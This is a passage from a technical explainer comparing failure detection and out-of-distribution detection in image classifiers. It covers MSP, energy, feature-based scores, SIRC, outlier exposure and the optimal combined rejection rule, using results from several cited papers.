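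The AUROC of each task splits along the same lines. Let C stand for correct ID inputs, W for wrong ID inputs and O for OOD inputs. Write A(C, O) for the AUROC of C against O, and likewise for the other pairs. If e is the classifier's error rate on ID inputs, then

AUROC for OOD detection = (1 − e) · A(C, O) + e · A(W, O)

AUROC for failure detection = (1 − w) · A(C, W) + w · A(C, O)

where w is the share of OOD inputs among all the inputs that deserve rejection. The term A(C, O) appears in both lines, so a score that separates new classes better from correct predictions helps with both tasks. The remaining terms conflict. Raising the scores of the wrong ID inputs, with everything else unchanged, tends to increase A(W, O) and reduce A(C, W).

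Suppose a classifier mislabels 20% of ID inputs. Let A(C, O) be the AUROC for separating its correct predictions from OOD inputs, and A(W, O) the AUROC for separating its wrong predictions from OOD inputs. If A(C, O) is 0.94 and A(W, O) is 0.60, the overall AUROC for OOD detection is 0.872. A new score that raises A(W, O) to 0.80 without changing A(C, O) raises the overall AUROC to 0.912. A paper could report this as a gain of four points, although correct predictions are no easier to tell from new classes.

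### Energy against MSP

The energy score is a common replacement for MSP in OOD detection. Its formula is

energy(x) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x))

A high value counts as a reason to accept the input. With two classes, the scores can order inputs in opposite ways:

| Logits | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 9) | 0.73 | 10.3 |
| (5, 0) | 0.993 | 5.0 |
| (10, 0) | 0.99995 | 10.0 |

MSP ranks (5, 0) well above (10, 9) because its two logits are further apart. Energy ranks (10, 9) above (5, 0) because its logits are larger. The last row has the same top logit as (10, 9) but no other logit close to it, so its prediction looks much safer, yet its energy is slightly lower.

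The two scores are related by

energy = top logit − log(MSP)

When the top logit stays the same, a less certain prediction has a higher energy, whereas a score for catching errors should be lower. This increase in energy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, and differences in the top logit can easily outweigh it. Energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, which may help to identify unfamiliar inputs but does not affect the softmax probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit, for example, raises the energy by 5 and leaves those probabilities unchanged.

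Xia and Bouganis argue that a score taken from the softmax probabilities should best reflect whether an ID prediction is right, because the usual training loss fits those probabilities to the labels of the training data. A score that moves away from them loses some of this information.

They tested the argument with ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, using nature photographs from iNaturalist as the OOD set. Energy was better than MSP at telling ID from OOD inputs overall, but no better at telling OOD inputs from correct ID predictions, with an AUROC of 94.1% against 94.2% for MSP. It was worse at telling correct from wrong ID predictions, at 82.1% against 90.4%. Energy did better at OOD detection because it gave wrong ID predictions scores closer to those of correct ones.

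Energy did better on other OOD sets. Averaged over nine of them, its AUROC for separating correctly classified ID inputs from OOD inputs was 92.1%, compared with 91.0% for MSP. Energy did well on textures, random noise and medical images, which look very different from ImageNet images. It did worse than MSP on new classes that resemble the known ones (82.0% against 85.6%).

Energy gains one point of AUROC on OOD inputs but loses eight on ID errors. The networks misclassified 19% of ID inputs, so by the formula for failure detection, energy becomes the better score only when about 60% of all inputs are OOD. At a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, energy has a larger advantage on OOD inputs, and this break-even point falls to about 30%. Few deployed classifiers would receive even 30% of their inputs from new classes.

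### Distances and feature norms

Some scores bypass the logits and use the network's features. For the Mahalanobis score, an engineer first computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class c, and a matrix Σ that describes how widely the features spread around those averages. An input with features h(x) then gets the score

s(x) = −min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

This score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class average, with differences counting less in directions where the features normally vary a lot.

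An example with just one feature and two equally common classes shows what the score leaves out. The classes have averages of −2 and 2 and each have a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier picks the class with the nearer average. The values in the error column hold if the input is ID.

| Feature value | Chance of error | Squared distance to nearest average | Training density |
|---|---|---|---|
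| 0 | 50% | 4 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 2.25 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 0.03% | 0 | 0.200 |
| 3.5 | below 0.0001% | 2.25 | 0.065 |
| 5 | below 0.0001% | 9 | 0.002 |

The inputs at 0.5 and 3.5 have the same Mahalanobis score, although the classifier gets about one in eight wrong at 0.5 and almost none at 3.5. The scores match because they depend only on the distance to the nearest class, while an input's ambiguity also depends on how close the second class is. As the threshold tightens, the input at 5 is rejected first, even though predictions for in-distribution inputs are safest there.

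Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) prove in *DOCTOR* that the best possible test for catching errors depends only on the probability that the prediction for an input is wrong. Any score that gives the same value to inputs with very different error probabilities must perform worse than that test. The true probability is unknown in practice, so their method estimates it from the softmax output, using either the largest value or the sum of the squares of all the values.

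Feature norms carry even less information about ambiguity than distances do. The simplest norm is the sum of the features' absolute values, used on the assumption that familiar inputs activate the network more strongly. But the cat with the hidden face could activate both cat and dog features and so have a large norm. A related score, Residual, measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which ID features mostly vary.

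Xia and Bouganis measured these scores on the same ResNet-50 networks. They also tested ViM, which combines Residual with energy, and GradNorm, which combines the feature norm with information from the softmax output.

| Score | AUROC, correct ID against wrong ID | AUROC, correct ID against OOD (mean of nine sets) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Energy | 82.1% | 92.1% |
| ViM | 80.6% | 92.3% |
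| GradNorm | 60.2% | 85.2% |
| Feature norm | 48.1% | 78.2% |
| Residual | 47.6% | 58.5% |

The feature norm and Residual were no better than chance at finding errors. On another architecture, DenseNet-121, the feature norm's AUROC was only 36.9%, so wrong predictions tended to have larger norms than correct ones. Yet on ResNet-50, the feature norm separated correct predictions from two kinds of OOD input, random noise and microscope images of tissue, with an AUROC of about 97%.

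The specialised scores were inconsistent even at OOD detection. At a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions, ViM wrongly accepted 0.3% of the noise images, compared with 57% for MSP. On iNaturalist, ViM wrongly accepted 57% of the images, compared with 33% for MSP.

### Class boundaries and low density

Zhu and colleagues explain the conflict using two side-by-side bell curves, much like the one-feature example. ID errors concentrate between the curves, where both classes are plausible, so a rule for catching errors should reject that middle region. A rule for OOD detection should reject inputs that are improbable under the training distribution compared with the OOD distribution. These may lie anywhere the training data are sparse, including the far side of either curve.

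MSP is close to 1 on the far side. The aeroplane that the classifier confidently labels a dog could be at 5 in the table, well beyond the average dog and even further from any cat. OOD inputs can also fall between the classes, where MSP is low, which is why MSP works tolerably well for both tasks.

They measured the cost on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three network architectures and averaged each result over three runs. For OOD detection, they used six sets of new-class images, including textures, house numbers and scenes. The results for one architecture, ResNet110, on CIFAR-100 were:

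| Method | AUROC, ID against OOD | AUROC, right against wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.2% | 84.9% |
| Energy | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Max-Logit | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| ODIN | 76.6% | 69.0% |
| LogitNorm | 82.5% | 79.6% |

ODIN divides the logits by a constant and slightly alters the input before computing softmax. LogitNorm trains a new network while holding the length of its logit vector fixed. All four alternatives did better than MSP at OOD detection and worse than MSP at misclassification detection in all 24 comparisons, which covered every architecture on both datasets.

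Selective risk also gets worse. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, replacing MSP with energy raised the AURC from 0.089 to 0.129. The network and its errors were the same, and only the order of rejection changed. Networks trained on the full thousand-class ImageNet showed the same pattern.

Better-calibrated confidence doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.7 are right. Zhu and colleagues found that calibration methods often didn't help with error ranking and could harm it. Focal loss, a training method, cut the calibration error of ResNet110 on CIFAR-100 from 15.0% to 5.7%, but the AUROC for separating right predictions from wrong ones fell slightly, from 84.9% to 84.6%. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less extreme probabilities, lowered that AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 81.4%.

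Calibration compares average confidence with accuracy and doesn't measure whether confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. A network that is right on 73% of images and gives every image a confidence of 0.73 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which predictions to reject.

### Label uncertainty and a change of source

MSP has a corresponding weakness as an OOD detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* distinguishes uncertainty about which known label is correct from uncertainty about whether an input is ID. Logit-based scores such as MSP measure the first, so they wrongly flag ambiguous ID inputs as OOD and miss OOD inputs to which the network confidently gives a known label.

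Many ImageNet photographs are ambiguous ID inputs because they contain several objects but have only one official label. The researchers used human annotations to find photographs to which several labels apply. The networks were much less certain about these than about other ImageNet photographs, and logit-based scores separated them from new-class images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. An OOD detector should not reject these photographs, since they come from the training distribution.

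The opposite failure occurred on the "Striped" class of Textures, a dataset of surface photographs. ImageNet has no such class, but every logit-based score tested was close to chance at separating striped surfaces from ImageNet photographs. In a smaller test, a network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, and its confidence on them looked just like its confidence on real trucks.

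The researchers tested 14 networks against three OOD sets and set the threshold so that 95% of ImageNet images passed. On average, 66.5% of the OOD images also wrongly passed under MSP. The rate was also over 60% for max-logit, energy and entropy, so choosing another logit-based score helped little.

The same paper reports a similar failure for text. BART, a language model, was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the usual threshold, about 95% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions passed as ID. This is a very poor result for OOD detection, but the caption pairs have the same three possible labels as the training pairs, so the change is a covariate shift, and BART may well judge many of them correctly.

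The ambiguous ImageNet photographs also look different when the aim is to catch errors. Suppose a photograph shows a dog with a ball, and its official label is "dog". A network that divides its probability between the two may well answer "ball", and the benchmark will count that as an error. A low MSP is a useful warning here. The tendency to reject ambiguous inputs, which makes MSP a flawed OOD detector, is exactly what makes it useful for predicting errors. (Some of these errors exist only because the benchmark allows one answer, and a user might be happy with "ball".)

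*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) treats this overlap as a fault. It studies classifiers trained on partly wrong labels and finds that misclassified ID inputs with low confidence receive energy scores in the same range as OOD inputs. After a split at the median MSP, the low-confidence half contained 93.2% of the misclassified inputs, pooled over the experiments. The paper calls these low-confidence errors "OOD impostors" because they make it hard to recognise new classes. A system designed only to avoid wrong answers does not need to distinguish them from OOD inputs, and correct predictions remained better separated from the OOD inputs.

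### What the features can reveal

Feature-based scores avoid some of these problems because they don't measure label uncertainty. But they can only use features that the network has learned, and training a network to tell known classes apart doesn't require it to learn features that would identify an unknown one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives the example of a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which was 95% accurate on those classes. The features it produced for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated ID from OOD with an AUROC of only 0.537.

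To estimate how much of this error a better score could remove, the researchers built an "oracle". They trained a linear classifier on features from ImageNet networks, using labelled ID and OOD examples that a real detector would not have, and tested it on fresh examples. With ImageNet-OOD as the source of new classes, the oracle fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC even for the largest network, which was pre-trained on images from across the internet.

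The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find. But if two inputs have identical features, no score computed from those features can tell them apart, and this applies to failure detection too. If an image of a dog has exactly the same features as a clear image of a cat, it will get the same logits, label and confidence.

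In a second experiment, on features that do differ, the researchers reduced the feature vectors to between 32 and 256 main directions. For each OOD set, they kept the number of directions that gave the best Mahalanobis result. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, so the standard distance had been giving weight to many irrelevant directions. With one network, however, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detection of Textures and iNaturalist worse. A designer who doesn't know what kind of OOD input to expect can't know in advance which directions to keep.

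Instead of a classifier, one could train a generative model to estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution, but a low probability alone doesn't show that an input came from elsewhere. Suppose the training data contain a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat, with cats and dogs equally common. Each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that captures the breeds accurately will give dogs lower probabilities, even though every dog is ID.

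The same paper has a numerical example in which a worse model is the better detector. ID inputs are normally distributed around 0 and OOD inputs around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true ID density is the same at −2 and 2, but an input at 2 is far more likely to be OOD. Ranking inputs by this density gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the centre of the ID data far to the left gives inputs a lower density the further right they are, and its AUROC is 0.92. The true density does worse because distinguishing ID from OOD inputs requires comparing two distributions, and it describes only one of them.

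### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A popular proposal splits a network's uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves. If a photograph hides an animal's face, more training photographs won't reveal it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, so more data can reduce it. Many researchers hope that aleatoric uncertainty will mark ambiguous ID inputs and epistemic uncertainty will mark OOD inputs.

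The usual way to separate them is to consider many plausible settings of the network's parameters, θ. Let H be the entropy of a set of class probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes have equal shares. Then

H(average prediction) = average of H(prediction given θ) + I(y; θ)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is I(y; θ), the mutual information between label and parameters, which measures how much the predictions differ across parameter settings.

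If two networks each assign a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.5 to "dog", their predictions match, and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric because it comes from ambiguity in the input. If one network instead assigns a probability of 1 to "cat" and the other assigns 1 to "dog", all of the uncertainty is epistemic. The average prediction is 0.5 for each class in both cases, so its MSP is also 0.5 in both.

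*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that epistemic uncertainty is still uncertainty about labels. It shrinks as the ID data grow, because fewer parameters remain plausible, and with unlimited ID data it would disappear. But a photograph of an aeroplane would still be OOD for a model trained on unlimited photographs of cats, so epistemic uncertainty is not a reliable sign of OOD inputs.

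The researchers illustrated this with a final layer that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks using features from an ImageNet network. They estimated the uncertainty in that layer's parameters. As they added training data, the range of plausible parameters narrowed and OOD detection became worse, approaching the result of a single network without epistemic uncertainty.

The argument is strongest for a small model like this one, whose parameters the data can determine. In a large network, different parameter settings may agree on every ID input and disagree on all others. Even unlimited ID data could not distinguish such settings, so some epistemic uncertainty about OOD inputs would remain. One experiment on a final layer can't show how much of that uncertainty a practical method would capture.

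Failure detection may not require separating uncertainty about ambiguous ID inputs from uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. Xia and Bouganis point out that both kinds of input should be rejected when their predictions are likely to be wrong, so confusing the two may do no harm. The distinction matters more when they call for different responses, for instance if a doctor should review ambiguous scans while an engineer should check the machine that produced unfamiliar ones.

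### Outlier exposure

The methods so far mostly work with a network trained only on ID data. Outlier exposure changes the training itself. The designer collects a set of images outside the known classes and trains the network to be uncertain about them. The loss has two parts:

L = average over ID data of CE(f(x), y) + α · average over outliers of CE(f(x′), u)

f(x) stands for the network's class probabilities, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving too little probability to the target. The target for an ID image is its correct label y, and the target for an outlier x′ is u, which gives every class the same probability. The constant α sets the weight of the second part. A cat-and-dog classifier trained with aeroplanes as outliers would learn to give an aeroplane a probability of 0.5 for each label.

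Zhu and colleagues found that this training made ID errors harder to detect. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions fell by between one and two points on all three architectures. The effect was larger at a fixed threshold. The threshold that accepted 95% of ResNet110's correct predictions also accepted 71% of its wrong ones, up from 66% after ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues argue that training a network to separate ID from OOD inputs narrows the range of its confidence on all ID inputs, whether it classifies them correctly or not.

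Outlier exposure can also make the classifier less accurate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compares two ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and one with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection of new classes on most test sets, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. The network's accuracy fell on ID images. It also dropped by over 10% under covariate shift, including on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and pictures of the same classes from other collections.

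A drop of that kind seriously harms selective classification. An ordinary network may label the red-lit cat correctly, but a network that has learned to be uncertain about unusual pictures may get it wrong, and no confidence score can then correct the prediction. The experiment covers one architecture, one ID dataset and one set of outliers, so the drop may be larger or smaller in other settings.

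Adding an explicit "other" class has similar limits. The same researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

Training with outliers can improve error ranking instead of harming it. Zhu and colleagues report that OpenMix, a training method that uses outlier images to help a classifier recognise its own mistakes, raised ResNet110's AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 92.1%. It also slightly improved accuracy. The effect of outliers seems to depend more on what the network learns to do with them than on whether it sees any.

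### Improving both tasks at once

If both tasks share the term A(C, O), some methods should help with both, most obviously training a better classifier. Across 54 networks, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* finds that MSP generally detects new classes better as ImageNet accuracy rises. The relationship is nearly linear for weaker networks and looser above about 75% accuracy, where the pre-training data make a larger difference. Some of the best results came from networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come, so those networks had effectively seen the "new" classes before.

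Zhu and colleagues propose training for flat minima. A minimum is a setting of the network's weights at which the training loss is low, and it is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Their method combines two existing techniques. One averages the weights from different stages of training. The other, sharpness-aware minimisation, minimises the worst loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights θ:

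minimise over θ: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε)

They reason that a correct prediction can stay correct when the weights change only if its class scores well above the others. Flat minima should therefore leave a wider gap in confidence between right and wrong predictions. They had also noticed that, late in ordinary training, accuracy kept rising while the ranking of errors got worse. With flat minima, the ranking kept improving until training ended.

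On CIFAR-10, the method helped with both tasks. For ResNet110, the AUROC rose from 90.1% to 94.1% for right against wrong and from 89.9% to 93.8% for ID against OOD, using MSP for both. CIFAR-100 gave a less tidy result. Each cell gives the AUROC after ordinary training, then after training for flat minima:

| Network | Right against wrong, MSP | ID against OOD, MSP | ID against OOD, energy |
|---|---|---|---|
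| ResNet110 | 84.9% → 87.4% | 74.2% → 72.9% | 76.4% → 80.2% |
| WideResNet | 88.5% → 89.9% | 78.0% → 81.5% | 79.9% → 88.5% |
| DenseNet | 86.2% → 87.8% | 76.8% → 71.3% | 80.9% → 79.8% |

Error ranking improved on every network, but OOD detection with MSP got worse on two of the three. One possible reason is the term e · A(W, O) in the first formula. Lower confidence on wrong ID inputs brings them closer in confidence to OOD inputs. This has a larger effect on CIFAR-100, where about a quarter of ResNet110's predictions are wrong, than on CIFAR-10, where about 6% are.

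Switching to energy recovered most of the lost OOD detection performance. But the gains in error ranking were for MSP, while the best OOD results came from energy. The experiments therefore support using a single training method for both tasks more clearly than they support using a single score.

A small change to the score can improve OOD detection while barely worsening the detection of ID errors. In the ImageNet-200 experiments, Xia and Bouganis replaced MSP with the entropy of all the softmax probabilities. On ResNet-50, this lowered AUROC by 0.3 points on ID errors and raised it by 0.8 points on OOD inputs. Their combined score, SIRC, adds feature information to a softmax score and lowered AUROC on ID errors by less than 0.2 points.

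## What is the best rule when both likely errors and unknown classes must be rejected?

In this section, OOD inputs always belong to new classes, so answering one is always a mistake. SIRC is one of many ways to combine a score for likely errors with a score for unfamiliar inputs. If a designer knew exactly how ID and OOD inputs were distributed, the penalties for each outcome would determine the best combination. The derivation of this best combination builds on two older rules, one for rejecting likely errors and one for telling ID inputs from OOD inputs.

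### Chow's rule for likely errors

Suppose first that every input is ID. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c. The conditional risk of an input, risk(x), is the probability that the classifier's prediction for it is wrong. Answering therefore costs risk(x) on average, while rejecting costs c. Comparing the two gives Chow's rule:

accept x if risk(x) ≤ c

If a doctor's review is considered a fifth as bad as a wrong diagnosis, c is 0.2, and the system should answer whenever its prediction is at least 80% likely to be right. The risk is 1 minus the true probability of the predicted class, so thresholding MSP is Chow's rule with the softmax output in place of the true probability.

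A user who sets a minimum coverage instead of a cost also needs to rank ID inputs by conditional risk, because this ranking gives the lowest selective risk at any coverage (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023, *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*).

### The Neyman-Pearson rule for source

Now suppose that only the source of an input matters. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the input is under the two distributions:

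ratio(x) = Pₒᵤₜ(x) / Pᵢₙ(x)

In the OOD detection problem, a detector may reject at most a share b of the ID inputs. The ratio measures how much OOD probability the detector rejects for each unit of ID probability it rejects. The detector should therefore reject the inputs with the highest ratios first and stop when it reaches the limit. This is the Neyman-Pearson rule, and no other rule rejects a larger share of OOD inputs within the same limit.

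In the earlier example with ID inputs around 0 and OOD inputs around 2, the ratio is exp(2x − 2), which is 7.4 at 2 but about 0.002 at −2. The model with the wrong centre did so well because it happened to rank almost all inputs in the same order as the ratio does.

### Adding the two together

Let p be the share of inputs that are OOD. Rejecting an ID input still costs c. Let A be the cost of answering an OOD input and B the cost of rejecting one. At any given x, the expected costs are proportional to

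answer: (1 − p) · Pᵢₙ(x) · risk(x) + p · Pₒᵤₜ(x) · A

reject: (1 − p) · Pᵢₙ(x) · c + p · Pₒᵤₜ(x) · B

Dividing both lines by (1 − p) · Pᵢₙ(x) and rearranging shows that answering is cheaper when

risk(x) + weight × ratio(x) < c, where weight = (A − B) · p / (1 − p)

Here risk(x) is the chance of an error if the input is ID, and the second term accounts for the possibility that the input is OOD. Its weight grows as OOD inputs become more common or more harmful to answer.

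Suppose any wrong answer has a loss of 1, any rejection has a loss of 0.2, and there is one OOD input for every eight ID inputs. The threshold is then 0.2 and the weight is 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1.

| Input | Risk if ID | Ratio | Risk + 0.1 × ratio | Decision | Overall chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with its face hidden | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.31 | Reject | 31% |
| Fox that looks like a dog | 0.02 | 3 | 0.32 | Reject | 29% |
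| Ordinary cat | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.10 | Accept | 11% |
| Blurred animal | 0.15 | 1 | 0.25 | Reject | 24% |

The hidden-face cat fails because of its risk and the fox because of its ratio. The blurred animal fails although neither term exceeds 0.2, so two separate monitors, each with a threshold of 0.2 on one term, would both accept it. The pair that Dario and colleagues recommend can miss such inputs if the monitors work independently.

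The last column shows why the sum is the right quantity. The blurred animal has an 11% chance of being OOD, in which case any answer is wrong. If it is ID (an 89% chance), the prediction is wrong 15% of the time. The overall chance of a wrong answer is therefore 24%. When all wrong answers are equally bad and all rejections are equally bad, the combined rule is Chow's rule applied to this overall chance. Splitting it into a risk and a ratio lets a designer estimate the two separately.

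Both older rules are limiting cases of the combined rule. If no OOD inputs arrive, the weight on the ratio is zero and the combined rule reduces to Chow's rule. As the weight grows, differences in risk matter less, and the ranking approaches that of the Neyman-Pearson rule. On a chart with risk on the horizontal axis and the ratio on the vertical axis, the boundary is vertical for Chow's rule, horizontal for the Neyman-Pearson rule, and sloped for the combined rule.

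Narasimhan and colleagues derive a rule of the same form and describe it as an MSP rule whose threshold varies by input. With the costs above and accurate class probabilities, the rule accepts an input with a ratio of 0 only if its MSP is above 0.8, and an input with a ratio of 1 only if its MSP is above 0.9. It rejects every input with a ratio of 2 or more.

### What the theorem assumes

Franc and colleagues prove that a score of this form, the risk plus a multiple of the ratio, is optimal for three versions of the problem. The first uses costs, as above. In the second, the user sets the smallest acceptable share of ID inputs to answer and the largest acceptable share of OOD inputs to let through, then minimises the error rate on the accepted ID inputs. The third replaces the limit on OOD inputs with a minimum precision, where precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID. The first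 version gives the multiple directly, but the other two require a search for it.

The proofs assume that the designer knows both distributions and, in the cost and precision versions, the share of OOD inputs. The best classifier to pair with the rule is the Bayes classifier, which picks the label with the lowest expected loss. In the two versions with limits, the best rule has the same form for any fixed classifier, as long as risk(x) is that classifier's own risk. An input exactly on the boundary may require a random decision, but this rarely matters for continuous inputs. The theorems don't show how to learn the risk and the ratio from data.

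A synthetic example by Franc and colleagues shows how each older rule fails. It has one feature and three ID classes, centred at −1, 1 and 3. A quarter of the inputs are OOD and cluster tightly around 3. From the densities given, an ID prediction at 3 has only a 9% chance of being wrong, so Chow's rule accepts inputs there, including many OOD ones, even though OOD inputs are about five times as dense as ID inputs at that point. At 0, midway between two classes, about half of the ID predictions are wrong, but the Neyman-Pearson rule readily accepts inputs there because the ratio of OOD to ID density is practically zero.

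Franc and colleagues required each rule to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. Ranking by risk alone could not meet both limits at any threshold. Ranking by the ratio alone met both, with an error rate of 15.7% on accepted ID inputs. The best combination of risk and ratio also met both, with an error rate of 13.3%.

The results on real images support the theory only weakly. One experiment used a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 images as OOD inputs and combined MSP with KNN, a score based on the distance to nearby training examples in feature space. When the system accepted 80% of ID inputs, the error rate on those inputs was 0.68% with MSP, 0.67% with KNN and 0.65% with both. Combining MSP with ViM gave no improvement over MSP alone. The limit on OOD inputs was loose enough for every method to meet. The weight given to each score was also chosen to minimize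 error on the test examples, so a combination could not have a higher error rate than either of its parts.

### How SIRC combines its scores

SIRC, short for softmax information retaining combination, came before these theorems. It takes a main score s₁, either MSP or negative entropy, and a second score s₂ from the network's features, either the feature norm or the negative of Residual. Xia and Bouganis combine them as

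SIRC(x) = −(m − s₁(x)) · (1 + exp(−b · (s₂(x) − a)))

where m is the highest possible value of s₁. A higher result counts in favour of accepting the input. If s₁ is MSP, then m is 1 and the first bracket is 1 − MSP, an estimate of the conditional risk. The second bracket multiplies that estimate by a penalty, which grows as the features look less familiar.

Xia and Bouganis set the two constants using only ID data. The constant a is three standard deviations below the mean of s₂ on ID inputs, and b is 1 divided by that standard deviation. Together they fix the penalty for every level of unfamiliarity. The last column below gives the MSP that an input needs to score as well as a typical input with an MSP of 0.800.

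| Standard deviations of s₂ below the ID mean | Penalty factor | MSP needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.815 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.895 |
| 5 | 8.39 | 0.975 |
| 7 | 55.6 | 0.996 |

Most ID inputs lie in the first rows or above the mean, where the penalty is close to 1, so SIRC ranks them almost as MSP does. Keeping this order matters because s₂ can't tell right ID predictions from wrong ones. Adding s₂ to MSP with a constant weight would disturb the order of ID inputs at every level of familiarity. SIRC lets s₂ have a large effect only where few ID inputs occur.

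On their ResNet-50 networks, Xia and Bouganis set the threshold so that 95% of correct predictions passed, then counted what else passed:

| Score | Wrong ID predictions accepted | OOD inputs accepted (mean of nine sets) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Entropy | 54.1% | 38.2% |
| SIRC, MSP with Residual | 52.1% | 35.0% |
| SIRC, entropy with Residual | 54.0% | 30.1% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
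| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |

Adding Residual to either softmax score let fewer OOD inputs through. It barely affected the detection of ID errors, unlike switching to energy or ViM.

SIRC also performs only slightly worse when its second score is bad. On frames from colonoscopy videos, Residual was worse than chance. ViM, which adds Residual to energy, accepted 44.6% of these frames, compared with 14.2% for energy alone. SIRC accepted 18.1%, compared with 17.6% for entropy alone. When OOD inputs have familiar-looking features, the penalty stays near 1 and SIRC behaves like its softmax score.

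MSP remained the best choice when ID errors made up most of the total penalty, because OOD inputs were rare or answering them carried a small penalty. SIRC with entropy and Residual did better in most other settings. Energy and ViM did worse than MSP at every tested setting when the new classes resembled the known ones.

Narasimhan and colleagues point out that SIRC multiplies its two parts, whereas the best rule adds them. The difference is largest for confident predictions. Suppose a strange input has an MSP of 0.9999 and its features lie five standard deviations below the mean. SIRC multiplies its estimated risk of 0.0001 by 8.39, but still ranks it above a typical input with an MSP of 0.999. The additive rule rejects any input with a high enough ratio, even if its estimated risk is zero.

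### Estimating the two terms

A plug-in estimator replaces each unknown quantity in the best rule with an estimate. MSP can provide an estimate of the risk, but estimating the ratio requires information about OOD inputs that the softmax output may not contain.

Suppose a picture has true probabilities of 9% for "cat", 1% for "dog" and 90% for "aeroplane". A softmax network with only cat and dog classes has no output for "aeroplane", so even a perfect one gives "cat" a probability of 0.90, which is the picture's maximum softmax probability (MSP). A second picture has true probabilities of 60% for "cat" and 40% for "dog", so its MSP is 0.60. The first picture therefore ranks higher by MSP, although it is probably an aeroplane. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that for any MSP threshold, there are distributions for which applying the threshold gives different decisions from the best rule. This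 is a worst-case result, and MSP often does reasonably well on ordinary image sets.

They propose two plug-in estimators. The "black-box" version needs only ID data. It uses MSP to estimate the risk, and any existing OOD score in place of the ratio. They also prove a bound on how far the estimated rule's loss can exceed that of the best rule. The bound depends on the average errors in the class probabilities and in the estimated probability that an input is ID, so it gives little reassurance if the OOD score, like a feature norm, was not fitted to estimate a ratio of probabilities.

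Their other version learns the ratio. It needs unlabelled "wild" inputs, which a deployed system can record and which mix ID with OOD. Let q be the share of ID inputs in this mixture. Then

Pₘᵢₓ(x) / Pᵢₙ(x) = q + (1 − q) · ratio(x)

A model trained to tell the labelled ID set from the wild set can estimate the left side. If q is 0.5 and the left side is 2 for some input, the ratio is (2 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 3. The method finds q by averaging the left side over inputs that cannot be OOD. The ratio is zero for such inputs, so the average equals q.

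Narasimhan and colleagues consider these inputs that are certainly ID easy to obtain, and use a random subset of ID data. A random subset works only if OOD inputs almost never resemble ID ones. In the extreme case where OOD inputs occur only where ID inputs also occur, the average is 1 for any q, so the formula for the ratio divides by zero.

The black-box version's results depended heavily on its OOD score. Narasimhan and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, and penalized answering an OOD input three times as heavily as an ID error. The table gives the average penalty for accepted predictions over all rejection rates, so lower is better.

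| OOD set | MSP | SIRC with Residual | Plug-in with Residual | Plug-in with feature norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| iNaturalist | 0.195 | 0.175 | 0.162 | 0.219 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

The plug-in with Residual did better than MSP on five of the eight OOD sets and worse on three. With the feature norm, it did worse on all eight. Both versions used the same formula, so the optimal formula can still do worse than MSP when the ratio is poorly estimated.

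The learned version worked best when the OOD inputs in the wild data came from the same source as those in the test. In that setting, with CIFAR-100 as the ID set, it had the lowest cost on five of seven OOD sets. In another experiment, the wild data contained a varied collection of random images and the test used images of house numbers. The learned version then had a cost of 0.289, compared with 0.204 for the plug-in with Residual, which used no OOD inputs for training.

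### Learning from ID data alone

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, study whether any method could learn the best rule from ID data. They state the task as

minimise (1 − α) · selective risk + α · share of OOD inputs accepted

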